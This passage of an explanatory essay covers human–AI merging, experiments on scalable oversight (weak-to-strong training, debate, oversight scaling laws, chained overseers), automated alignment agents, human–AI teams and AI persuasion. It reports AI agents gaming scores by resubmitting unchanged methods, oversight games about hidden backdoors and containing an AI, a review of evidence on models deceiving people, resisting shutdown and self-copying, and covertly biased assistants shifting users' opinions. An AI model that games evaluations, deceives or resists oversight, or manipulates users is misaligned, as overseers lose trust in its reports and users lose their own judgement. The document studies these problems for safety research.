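To everyone who had not merged, the owner and her program would together be a superintelligence. They would face the same control problem as before if the owner had no control over the program. If she had full control, they would face a human ruler whom they could neither outthink nor remove, so a merger that perfectly preserved her agency might threaten theirs more than one that did not.

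People left out would also become inferiors, which Chalmers hoped people could avoid. Spreading the technology widely, as Musk proposed, would reduce this danger, and several merged people with different interests might restrain one another.

In Scientific American's *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, Schneider worries that people will feel compelled to accept implants to stay competitive at work or in college, and she insists that enhancement should be truly optional. That seems hard to ensure if merging works as advertised and implants become widely used. A clerk who could no longer find a job without an implant would have little practical chance to refuse one, even with a legal right to do so.

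### Getting out again

People may also be unable to withdraw after the operation. Turner and Schneider mention fears that governments or companies might hack people's thoughts or cut off their access to their own implants. According to New Scientist, Clark has a milder worry that people who extend their minds into online AI services become vulnerable if the services stop working. The same article describes a spiral in which people who hand over mental work use their brains less and then hand over more. This would make withdrawal harder the longer they waited.

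A merged person might also never decide to withdraw from the merger. Merging makes the off-switch problem harder, because the machine would have access to the brain of the person who holds the switch. If the two act as one decision-maker, the machine part would influence the decision about whether to withdraw.

Regular periods of disconnection, scheduled in advance, would let the human part consider the question alone. This would work only while enough of her remained outside the machine to consider it. It would not work after a gradual replacement like Dave's, because no human part would be left to disconnect.

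### Which disputes evidence could settle

Experiments can show whether the human part of a merged being makes a difference. Researchers could change what the person wants, or replace her choices with random ones, and see whether the merged being acts differently. They could also disconnect her for a month and measure what she can still do. The time approval takes and the risks of surgery can be measured too.

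Researchers could partly test whether an interface changes people's goals by recording what they want before and after they receive it, and comparing them with people who did not. The results could show that the device changed their goals, but not whether the change was growth or corruption. Education also changes people's goals, and most are glad of it, so a change is not in itself evidence of corruption.

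Turner and Schneider describe a test that Schneider devised for whether chips can support consciousness. Surgeons would use a chip to replace tissue in a part of the brain responsible for some aspect of consciousness, and researchers would then ask the patients what had changed. If patients reported that part of their experience had gone, the chip would have failed. A pass would be much weaker evidence because, as Chalmers's own thought experiment implies, a chip that copied the tissue's behaviour perfectly would lead patients to report no change even if their experience had changed.

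The dispute about the extended mind is partly about words. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* explains that rival theorists accept that tools can be essential to thinking but deny that the tools are literally part of the mind. Both sides agree about everything Otto does, so observing him would not settle the dispute. Clark and Chalmers say they are arguing about how people ought to use the word "belief", and they favor the wider use because they think it explains more.

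Whether the person survives is the question that evidence is least likely to settle. A perfect upload of Dave would have all his memories and sincerely claim to be him, whichever theory of what a person is turns out to be true. Chalmers predicts that once people had friends and relatives who had gone through gradual replacement, the belief that it kills would seem faintly ridiculous. He may be right about what people would think, but their agreement would not show that Dave had survived. Turner and Schneider want regulators to require sellers of brain enhancements to tell customers about the dispute, much as drug companies have to disclose side effects.

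## Experiments in which the weaker supervise the stronger

People who do not merge with machines will have to supervise them from outside, and researchers can already test parts of that job. Developers train today's language models partly by asking people to rate answers and rewarding the model for those the raters prefer. This works while the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one, but it would not work for a million lines of complicated code that no rater could follow, an example from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods by which weaker overseers, often with help from AI, supervise stronger systems.

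### Stand-ins for people

Experiments on this problem need an overseer who is too weak to check the work, but the experimenters must know the right answers to judge whether the overseer succeeded. They could not know those answers if the work came from a real superintelligence. Researchers therefore use overseers who know less than they do, such as a small AI model or people without the relevant training or documents, and withhold the answers from them.

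*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment in which people answered difficult questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot. They did substantially better than the chatbot alone and better than they had done without it. This is encouraging, but the people could still catch many of the chatbot's mistakes, and they might not be able to if the machine were far more capable than they were.

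Small models are cheaper and faster to work with than people, and researchers can choose how large a capability gap to test. But small models may make different mistakes from people.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI asked what a strong model would learn from a weak teacher. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it answer new questions, then trained a much larger model on those answers, including the mistakes. They also trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers to measure how well it could do with a perfect teacher.

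Their measure was the share of the gap that the student recovered:

share recovered = (student − teacher) / (best possible − teacher).

For example, if the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the perfectly taught copy 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that only imitated its teacher would recover none of it.

The students nearly always beat their teachers. On a set of 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was roughly as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. In chess puzzles, the students recovered over 40% when the gap was small but almost nothing when the teacher was one of the smallest models. They usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. This result is the most worrying, because developers use such predictions to train models to behave as people want.

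A student can outdo its teacher because it already learned a great deal in its original training, and the teacher only has to show it which abilities to use. But a student that trains for too long on a weak teacher's answers also starts to learn the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues reduced this problem by rewarding the student for trusting its own confident answers when the teacher disagreed. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

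This result is encouraging for getting useful work out of a strong model, but its implications for control are more ambiguous. The student did better because it overruled its teacher, usually correctly. In the off-switch game, a confident machine with an unreliable owner also had an incentive to overrule her. The experiment measured the student's knowledge, and the student had no goals of its own that could lead it to resist. It therefore does not show that people could correct a strong model that disagreed with them about what it should do.

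Burns and colleagues list two other ways in which their experiment may have been too easy. A superhuman model would probably be very good at predicting people's judgments, so it could learn to give the answer a human rater would give instead of the true one, whereas their student models may have had more trouble imitating a small model. The students' training data also included a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks well, but nobody has written text that shows superhuman performance.

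Later theory supports the view that a poor teacher limits the student. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's errors and concludes that the main limits come from the weak teacher and from what the training rewards. The teacher must be fairly accurate, and its confidence must roughly match how often it is right. So the quality of human supervision would still matter even if the student were very capable.

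### Debate before a weaker judge

Another approach is to help the overseer. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers while a weaker judge decides between them. Each system would have a reason to point out the flaws in its opponent's argument, so the judge would not need to find the flaw in a clever but false one. The proposal works only if defending the truth is easier than defending a lie.

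Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about science-fiction stories. Only the debaters could read the story, but software confirmed which of their quotations were genuine. For comparison, some judges questioned a single "consultant", a model that argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

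| Judge | Accuracy without help | With a consultant | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

People who can read the whole story get at least 89% of such questions right, so the debates made up for nearly all of what the human judges had missed. Khan and colleagues also found that the judge became more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants. Persuasive machines may therefore be less dangerous to an overseer when they argue against each other.

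However, these judges lacked information, not ability. They could have understood the story if they had read it, and a genuine quotation often settled the question. A person facing a superintelligence might have all the relevant documents and still not understand them.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024) compared debate with consultancy on nine tasks, including mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Judges always did better with debate. A fairer test compares debate with judges answering on their own. Debate helped when the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, but it gave a weaker judge little or no advantage when the judge and debaters had the same information.

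Real AI systems would normally argue for the answer they favoured, so Kenton and colleagues also let the models choose which answer to defend. A single consultant convinced judges as easily when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. Judges who heard a debate were much better at spotting a wrong choice, though slightly worse at accepting a right one. A developer who trained a model on weak judges' verdicts would therefore be less likely to reinforce its mistakes if the judges had heard a debate.

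### When debate helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) helps to explain the mixed results. It studied code and logic problems in which one model proposes an answer and another criticises it. Debate helped in the three most capable of the five pairings of models. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the other two pairings, judges did much less checking of their own once they had a critic. A single independent criticism gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

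These conditions become harder to meet together as the gap in capability widens. A more capable critic can give more useful criticism, but the judge may find its claims harder to check. A judge who can't check them has to take the critic's word.

A judge may find it easier to check an agreement than to choose between two skilled opponents. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, this improved results by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge but made them slightly worse for two stronger judges. The result comes from one pair of models, and the method relies on the two not agreeing on the same wrong answer.

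Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked whether small models are good stand-ins for people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports their experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules). A judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half the judges started with a mistaken view of the topic. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but a single consultant did not improve it. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise was not statistically significant.

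The improvement is real but modest, since random guessing would have scored 50%. People's score rose to 65.3% when several judges cast weighted votes.

Model judges did not show the same pattern. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The comparison with people is not quite fair, because the models already knew most of the answers and had less to gain. Even so, the results suggest that experiments with model judges may underestimate what people can do. They also mean that a company can't assume debate will work equally well if it replaces human judges with models.

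### How success falls as the gap grows

Most of these experiments compare a few pairs of overseers and supervised systems. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to find the general relationship in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger opponent, and measured skill with Elo ratings, which chess players use. If the overseer's rating is *G* and the opponent's is *H*, the overseer's expected score is

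*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%. If the overseer is 400 points behind, the exponent is 1 and the overseer's expected score is 1/11, or about 9%. At 800 points behind, it is 1/101, or about 1%.

A model's rating for a particular game can differ from its rating for general ability. Engels and colleagues took general ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, and worked out how skill at each game rises with general ability. They expected that a small gain in general ability would not help a player below some minimum level, and that further gains would stop helping beyond some higher level. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, even if one is far more intelligent. A weaker overseer could therefore keep up with a superintelligence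 at a task where extra ability stops helping at a low enough level.

They studied four games, and used the results to estimate how often oversight would succeed with a gap of 400 points in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the hidden opponent in a party game | 13.5% |
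| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden fault in a computer program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI contained in a role-playing exercise | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest estimated success rate, at 51.7%, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time. In the other games, a random player would almost never win. The estimates fall further as the capability gap grows.

The Elo formula alone does not explain why some of these figures are close to 9%, because a 400-point lead in general ability can be worth more or less than 400 points in a particular game. In Backdoor Code, for instance, the overseer gained little from greater general ability while the opponent gained a lot. In Debate, the judge gained and the debaters did not. Developers could therefore improve their chances by choosing forms of oversight that favour the overseer, even if they could not narrow the gap in general ability.

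The direction of these results is more trustworthy than the exact success rates. Engels and colleagues calculated the rates from curves fitted to the results, not by counting how often real systems escaped control. The opponents were language models told to play a part, the games were much simpler than real oversight, and votes on a website are a rough guide to general ability.

### Overseers in a chain

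The estimates in the table also allow for oversight in steps, an old idea in AI safety. People would supervise a system slightly more capable than themselves and, once they trusted it, use it to help supervise a more capable one, and so on. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a version that trains models to predict human preferences, then uses them to help train more capable models of the same kind.

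Each step is easier than crossing the whole gap at once, but every step has to work. If ten independent steps each succeed 95% of the time, all ten succeed about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). For the whole chain to be 95% reliable, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

Real steps may not be independent. The chain could do better than 60% if one advantage, such as a good method for detecting lies, made every step work. It could do worse if a small misunderstanding at one step made the next overseer less reliable.

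Whether it is worth adding steps depends on how much the game favours the overseer. For example, suppose the gap is 800 points, and every extra point of general ability adds one point of skill for both sides. The formula used by Engels and colleagues then gives these chances that the whole chain succeeds:

| Number of steps | Overseer beats an equally able opponent 50% of the time | 85% of the time | 97% of the time |
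|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 24% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 13% | 58% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 17% | 68% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 11% | 65% |

When neither side has an advantage, adding steps makes oversight fail more often, because the overseer is more likely to lose than win at each step. When the overseer has a strong advantage, four steps do far better than one, but eight do slightly worse than four because there are more chances to fail. Even the best chain in the table fails about a third of the time.

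Burns and colleagues tried something similar by placing two models of intermediate size between the weakest teacher and the strongest student. This helped considerably in chess, where large gaps between teacher and student had been a problem. It helped only a little with language tasks, and not at all with predicting which answers people prefer, which is the kind of task that matters most for alignment.

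People might also have to succeed repeatedly. If developers built a new system every year, and each had a 5% chance of causing a permanent loss of control, the chance of having lost control would reach about 50% after 13 or 14 years. By comparison, Engels and colleagues note that American regulators expect a nuclear reactor's chance of core damage to be below 1 in 10,000 per year.

### Letting machines do the research

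The chain would be more promising if AI could make each step more reliable. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which gives evidence that AI can help. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception, flattery and invented facts. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour, looked at the scores and tried again, for up to two days.

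The agents reduced all ten problems. For each problem, their top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen, which makes it less likely that they had merely trained the model to pass particular tests. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had practised on, and mostly still worked when another AI questioned the models over several turns.

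Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best methods beat the best human ideas on all seven problems for which people had proposed any. However, the researchers could not see their results and try again, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150. Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison. A fairer conclusion is that agents can try many more ideas than people, at about $4 an hour instead of $150.

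In this work, stronger models mostly corrected weaker ones. The five main target models for the ten problems were small, with roughly two to seven billion parameters each, and far less capable than the agents that retrained them. In a further early test, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained a much more capable target, an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 2,400 training examples, its alignment scores came close to the released version's on the ten problems, which were the only ones the researchers measured.

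People also decided in advance what counted as success. Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because public tests for them already existed, and contrast them with harder research tasks such as scalable oversight itself. The agents still needed watching, because they cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for instance by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. The researchers excluded those runs.

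*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains what could go wrong without such tests if each AI agent helps to align a more capable successor. Much of the alignment research would involve vague questions whose answers are hard to check, so people and agents could all miss the same errors. They would then be confident that the next agent was aligned when it wasn't, even if no agent had tried to deceive anyone. Because no one would have noticed the failure, developers could go on to the next step when they might otherwise have stopped.

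The two papers are compatible. If tests could detect most failures in a chain, automated researchers could make each step considerably safer. They would help less with failures that nobody had thought to measure, which could become a larger share of the total as the measurable ones disappeared.

### Would the stronger system resist?

Experiments on oversight often assign the stronger system the role of an opponent, which doesn't show whether real systems would take that role. In October 2026 Uuk and colleagues reviewed the evidence on eight properties that could help a system escape human control or lead it to try. Three of them independently graded each of 19 studies and settled disagreements by majority vote. They asked whether a study measured the property it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold in real use.

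A serious failure on any of these points made the evidence "speculative". Lesser doubts on most of them made it "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on which way it pointed. A rating of "highly plausible" or "highly implausible" required good marks on most points. The reviewers also worked out how their verdicts would change if the graders had been stricter or more lenient.

| Property | Strict grading | Actual verdict | Lenient grading |
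|---|---|---|---|
| Acting independently towards goals | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Copying itself without help | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Carrying a wrong goal over from training | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Persuading people | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Exploiting flaws in how developers reward it | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
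| Resisting shutdown | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Understanding its own situation | Highly implausible | Weakly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Deceiving people to reach a goal | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

The evidence on deception is the strongest, because it comes from seven assessments and holds up under strict grading. But in most of the experiments, researchers told or strongly encouraged the model to pursue some goal, so the results provide little evidence of how often a model would deceive people without such encouragement. The evidence on shutdown has a similar weakness, since the researchers put models in artificial crises where harmful action was the only way to preserve their goals. A model might have been solving the puzzle it was given, or playing a role.

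The overall verdict of "weakly plausible" summarises these grades and is not a probability. If researchers repeated the experiments under realistic conditions and got the same results, the verdict could rise to "highly plausible" even though the models, and the actual chance of losing control of them, had not changed. Uuk and colleagues also decline to combine the eight verdicts into one estimate, because nobody knows how the properties work together or whether having all of them would be enough.

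Their choice of studies may have skewed the result. They preferred influential work, and striking demonstrations tend to attract more attention than experiments that find nothing. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since even a favourable selection produced only weak evidence. They are right about the quality of the evidence, but the share of positive findings may still exaggerate how often models behave badly. Their search ended in August 2025, so it could not include the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

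Whether models understand their own situation matters for every experiment on oversight. A system that knew it was being tested might behave differently from one that thought it was in real use, and its good behaviour in the laboratory would then be a poor guide to its behaviour in use. The best study in the review found evidence against this ability, and the positive studies could not distinguish real self-knowledge from memorised answers. The review's verdict on this question is the only one that reverses depending on how strict the grader is.

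## Experiments in which people and machines share decisions

Many people already work with AI more closely than an overseer who judges its work from outside. They take its advice before deciding, or let it finish their sentences. This is far from merging, but it lets experimenters study what the person contributes to a joint result. Most experimenters instead measure how good the result is, which doesn't show how much the person contributed. A pair could do very well because the person left everything to the machine, or badly because the person insisted on having a say.

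### How well the pairs perform

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The paper compared their scores using Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

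On average, pairs of a person and a machine did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23).

The average hides a difference that matters more for the capability gap. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both of them (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One group of researchers found both patterns using the same experimental design:

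| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, the person made the final decision after seeing what the AI proposed. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

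Each review is either fake or genuine, so overruling the machine is correct whenever the machine is wrong. The drop in accuracy from 73% to 69% means that, for every hundred reviews, people changed four more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Overruling improves accuracy only if the machine is wrong in more than half of the cases people overrule. This machine was wrong about 27% of the reviews, so people had to pick reviews on which it erred about twice as often as usual. If it had been wrong only 1% of the time, they would have had to pick reviews on which it erred fifty times as often. Similarly, in the off-switch game, consulting an owner who made mistakes was worthwhile only while the machine was unsure enough.

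The lower score also shows that people had some influence over the result. If they had accepted every answer, the pair would have scored 73%.

Pairs also lost performance when they had to choose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27), but seemed to gain when they had to create something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). The gain rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. The difference may arise because creative work includes much routine filling in, which a person can leave to the machine while supplying the idea. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the machine each made the whole decision, and then one had to give way. Only three of the experiments divided the work in advance.

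Most of these systems predate today's chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. By late October 2026 their analysis covered 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35), though only 54 experiments allowed the second comparison.

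The two reviews suggest that better models haven't made the problem go away, but they don't establish that people become more of a hindrance as AI improves. Although the figure fell from −0.23 to −0.35, the margins of error overlap, the reviews cover different tasks, and the newer figure shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. Pairs that divided the work did better, which fits the earlier explanation, but the experiments differed in other ways too. The automated method is also fairly new, and its designers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

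### What happened to human–computer chess teams

Chess has a longer record and covers a much wider gap in ability between people and machines. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The following year Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which each player could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In his essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov explained that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Both players could concentrate on strategy, but the result depended less on which of them was better.

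In 2005 an online chess tournament let people enter with any combination of humans and computers. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had machines. The human contribution was still decisive, but it consisted of skill in directing the programs to look deeply into the right positions rather than a better understanding of chess.

The engines kept improving. The best are now rated more than 700 points above the best human players, and under the Elo formula a gap that large gives the weaker player an expected score of less than 2%. The figure is rough because engines and people seldom play each other and so have separate rating lists. Someone who overruled such an engine in an ordinary game would nearly always choose a worse move.

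In correspondence chess, players have days to think, and the main international federation allows them to use engines. Players still choose the openings and decide which lines the computer should spend more time on, but these choices rarely win games, because nearly all games at the top level end in draws. Chess is probably a draw with perfect play, so very strong opponents may have little room to beat each other, with or without human help. The draws may therefore not be entirely due to humans having nothing useful to add.

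Human–computer teams therefore remained useful for years after a computer beat the world chess champion, much as one of Bostrom's readers expected of people with brain interfaces. The teams' advantage then dwindled. The same change could take much longer in other kinds of work, because chess has fixed rules and undisputed results, and an engine can practise against itself millions of times.

### Suggestions that change the writer's mind

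A chess player wants to win, regardless of what her engine suggests. But a person writing down her opinions may not have decided what she thinks, so an assistant can influence what she tries to say as well as how well she says it.

For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant, based on the 2020 language model GPT-3, that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. For half of these people, the researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue that social media is good, and for the other half, that it is bad.

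Compared with people who wrote alone, those with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue in favour of social media, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue against it. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant moved opinions by a similar amount in the other direction.

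Laziness explains only part of the effect on the writing. People who finished quickly followed the assistant more closely, but participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and even those who spent four to six minutes on a five-sentence post shifted towards the assistant's view. Only 30% of participants found the assistant's suggestions unbalanced when it disagreed with them, and only 10% did when it agreed.

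The experiment had two obvious weaknesses. It covered a single topic on which many people have no firm view, and it surveyed people straight after they wrote. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues addressed the first in two further experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* (2026), the topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons. People's views moved almost half a point towards the assistant's position on a five-point scale, and even those who accepted none of its suggestions shifted towards it.

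The same suggestions had less effect when people read them as a fixed text, so people seem easier to influence while they are writing. Warning people that the assistant was biased, before or after they used it, made no difference.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens by interviewing 19 people who had just used an opinionated assistant. The researchers replayed each session on screen to help the writer recall her thoughts. When writers paused to work out their next point, a complete sentence would appear before they had finished. One said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Writers then asked themselves whether they agreed with the sentence, which is easier than thinking of one, and kept it if they had no objection. One man had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but ended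 up listing its harms because the suggestions "weren't wrong".

Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. The more often the assistant raised a topic, the more people wrote about it, even in the sentences they composed themselves. Yet the writers the team interviewed felt in full control, since they could reject or change anything. They did decide what to keep, but the assistant strongly influenced which arguments they considered, and therefore which ones they could choose.

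These assistants were deliberately one-sided, but ordinary ones can also change how a writer comes across. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found this with three leading models. The researchers had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political questions, then gave each writer an AI version of the same opinion to edit until it reflected their view. Writers changed the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, mostly in small ways, and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. About 10,000 other people then read the paragraphs without knowing which were which, and judged the writers to be better informed, more confident and more politically extreme when they had used AI.

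Writers said they would dislike seeming more extreme, but warning them about it didn't make them edit more or choose the AI's version less often. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position didn't help either. Generating several drafts and picking the least distorting one reduced the problem, but people liked those drafts less.

Some of the AI paragraphs may have been closer to what the writers believed. A hesitant writer may hold stronger views than her prose conveys, and about half of those who preferred the AI's version said that it expressed their opinion better. The assistant might increase such a writer's agency. But editing was, in Chin and colleagues' terms, something the writers could do and usually didn't, so their freedom to change every word is poor evidence that they controlled what readers took them to believe.

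*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, saw an AI system's verdict, and could then change their answer. They changed it 33% of the time when the system disagreed with them and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. The system was biased, and working with it made their own judgements more biased.

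### When the machine sets out to persuade

A machine merged with a person could also argue with her. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well current AI systems and humans, including experts, persuade people. British participants rated a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they could win up to £1,000.

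| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 13 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI that beat them and had seen what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was still small enough to be due to chance. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies clearly did better than the AI average.

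The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. In a final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. A conversation with a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and one with an AI system by about 21 pence. All the conversations were in writing, which suits a language model, and the experts might do better in person.

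The AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. It sent messages of almost 300 words within a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to a debater's speed and message length, its effect fell by about four points and it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it would be. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people could barely tell when they were hearing false claims.

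In this experiment, slowing the connection down made the machine less persuasive, which raises a difficulty for Musk's argument that people need a faster connection to computers. The comparison isn't exact, because Musk mostly wants to get information out of the brain faster, and a device that only did that would not deliver arguments any faster. But a link that was fast in both directions could give the machine part more opportunity to influence the human part, which might have less time to think of objections.

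A machine can also persuade the person overseeing it. One-sided persuasion resembles what the "consultants" did in the debate experiments, where they won over judges whether or not they were right. A second AI arguing the other side might protect people here too, though Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The AI's effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

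### Copilots for brain signals

The experiments closest to physical merging involve movement. A brain–computer interface that reads signals through the scalp picks up a weak, noisy version of what the user intends, so a cursor it controls tends to wander. An AI "copilot" can predict where the user wants the cursor to go and help her move it there.

In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues tested an AI copilot with four people, one of whom was paralysed. Each wore a cap of electrodes and did two tasks. In the first, they moved a cursor to one of eight targets on a screen and held it there. The copilot inferred the intended target from the user's movements so far and steered the cursor towards it. In the second, they used a robotic arm to move blocks around a table, and the copilot used a camera to locate the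 blocks. With the copilot, the paralysed participant hit targets at 3.9 times his unaided rate. He could also move the blocks to the right places, which he could not do without it.

Here the copilot produced much of the movement, but the user plausibly gained control in Chin and colleagues' sense, because he could achieve goals that he couldn't before. Choosing one of eight targets takes only three bits of information, so the copilot could supply the rest of the movement without taking that choice away from him.

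A high success rate alone would not show that the user is in control. Suppose a woman wants coffee on 95 mornings out of 100 and tea on the other five. A robot arm that ignored her brain signals and always fetched coffee would be right 95% of the time, but she would have no control over her drink. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the targets at random, so a copilot that ignored its user would usually have gone to the wrong place. However, the experimenters chose the targets, and the copilot had a list of the possible ones. In a kitchen, the user might want something that wasn't on the list.

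Other systems leave even more to the machine. *Noninvasive Human-Computer Interface Methods and Applications for Robotic Control* (2022) describes one in which people used brain signals to direct a robot in a distant place. They chose only the destination, and the robot navigated and turned its camera by itself.

### Measuring the feeling of control

Researchers measure the sense of agency in two main ways. The simpler is to ask people how much control they felt. But according to *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis*, people may give the answer they think the experimenter wants, and reflecting on the feeling might alter it.

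The other method uses an illusion about time. A person presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimates the gap between them. When the press is voluntary, people tend to judge the gap as shorter than it was. *The Forward Model* explains that the action seems to happen later than it did, and the tone earlier. Psychologists call this effect intentional binding and take stronger binding as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

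People's sense of control can weaken when a machine takes over. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012), people supervised a simulated aircraft with different amounts of automation. As the automation did more, they reported feeling less control and judged the gap between an action and its effect to be longer, which is an indirect sign of a weaker sense of control. The change was gradual, with no single point at which people stopped feeling responsible.

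*The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (2014) reviews an experiment by David Coyle and colleagues in which a computer helped people guide a mouse pointer to a target. Binding, a measure of the sense of agency, persisted when the help was mild but dropped significantly at medium and high levels. So a copilot may be able to improve someone's movements, up to a point, while they still feel like the person's own.

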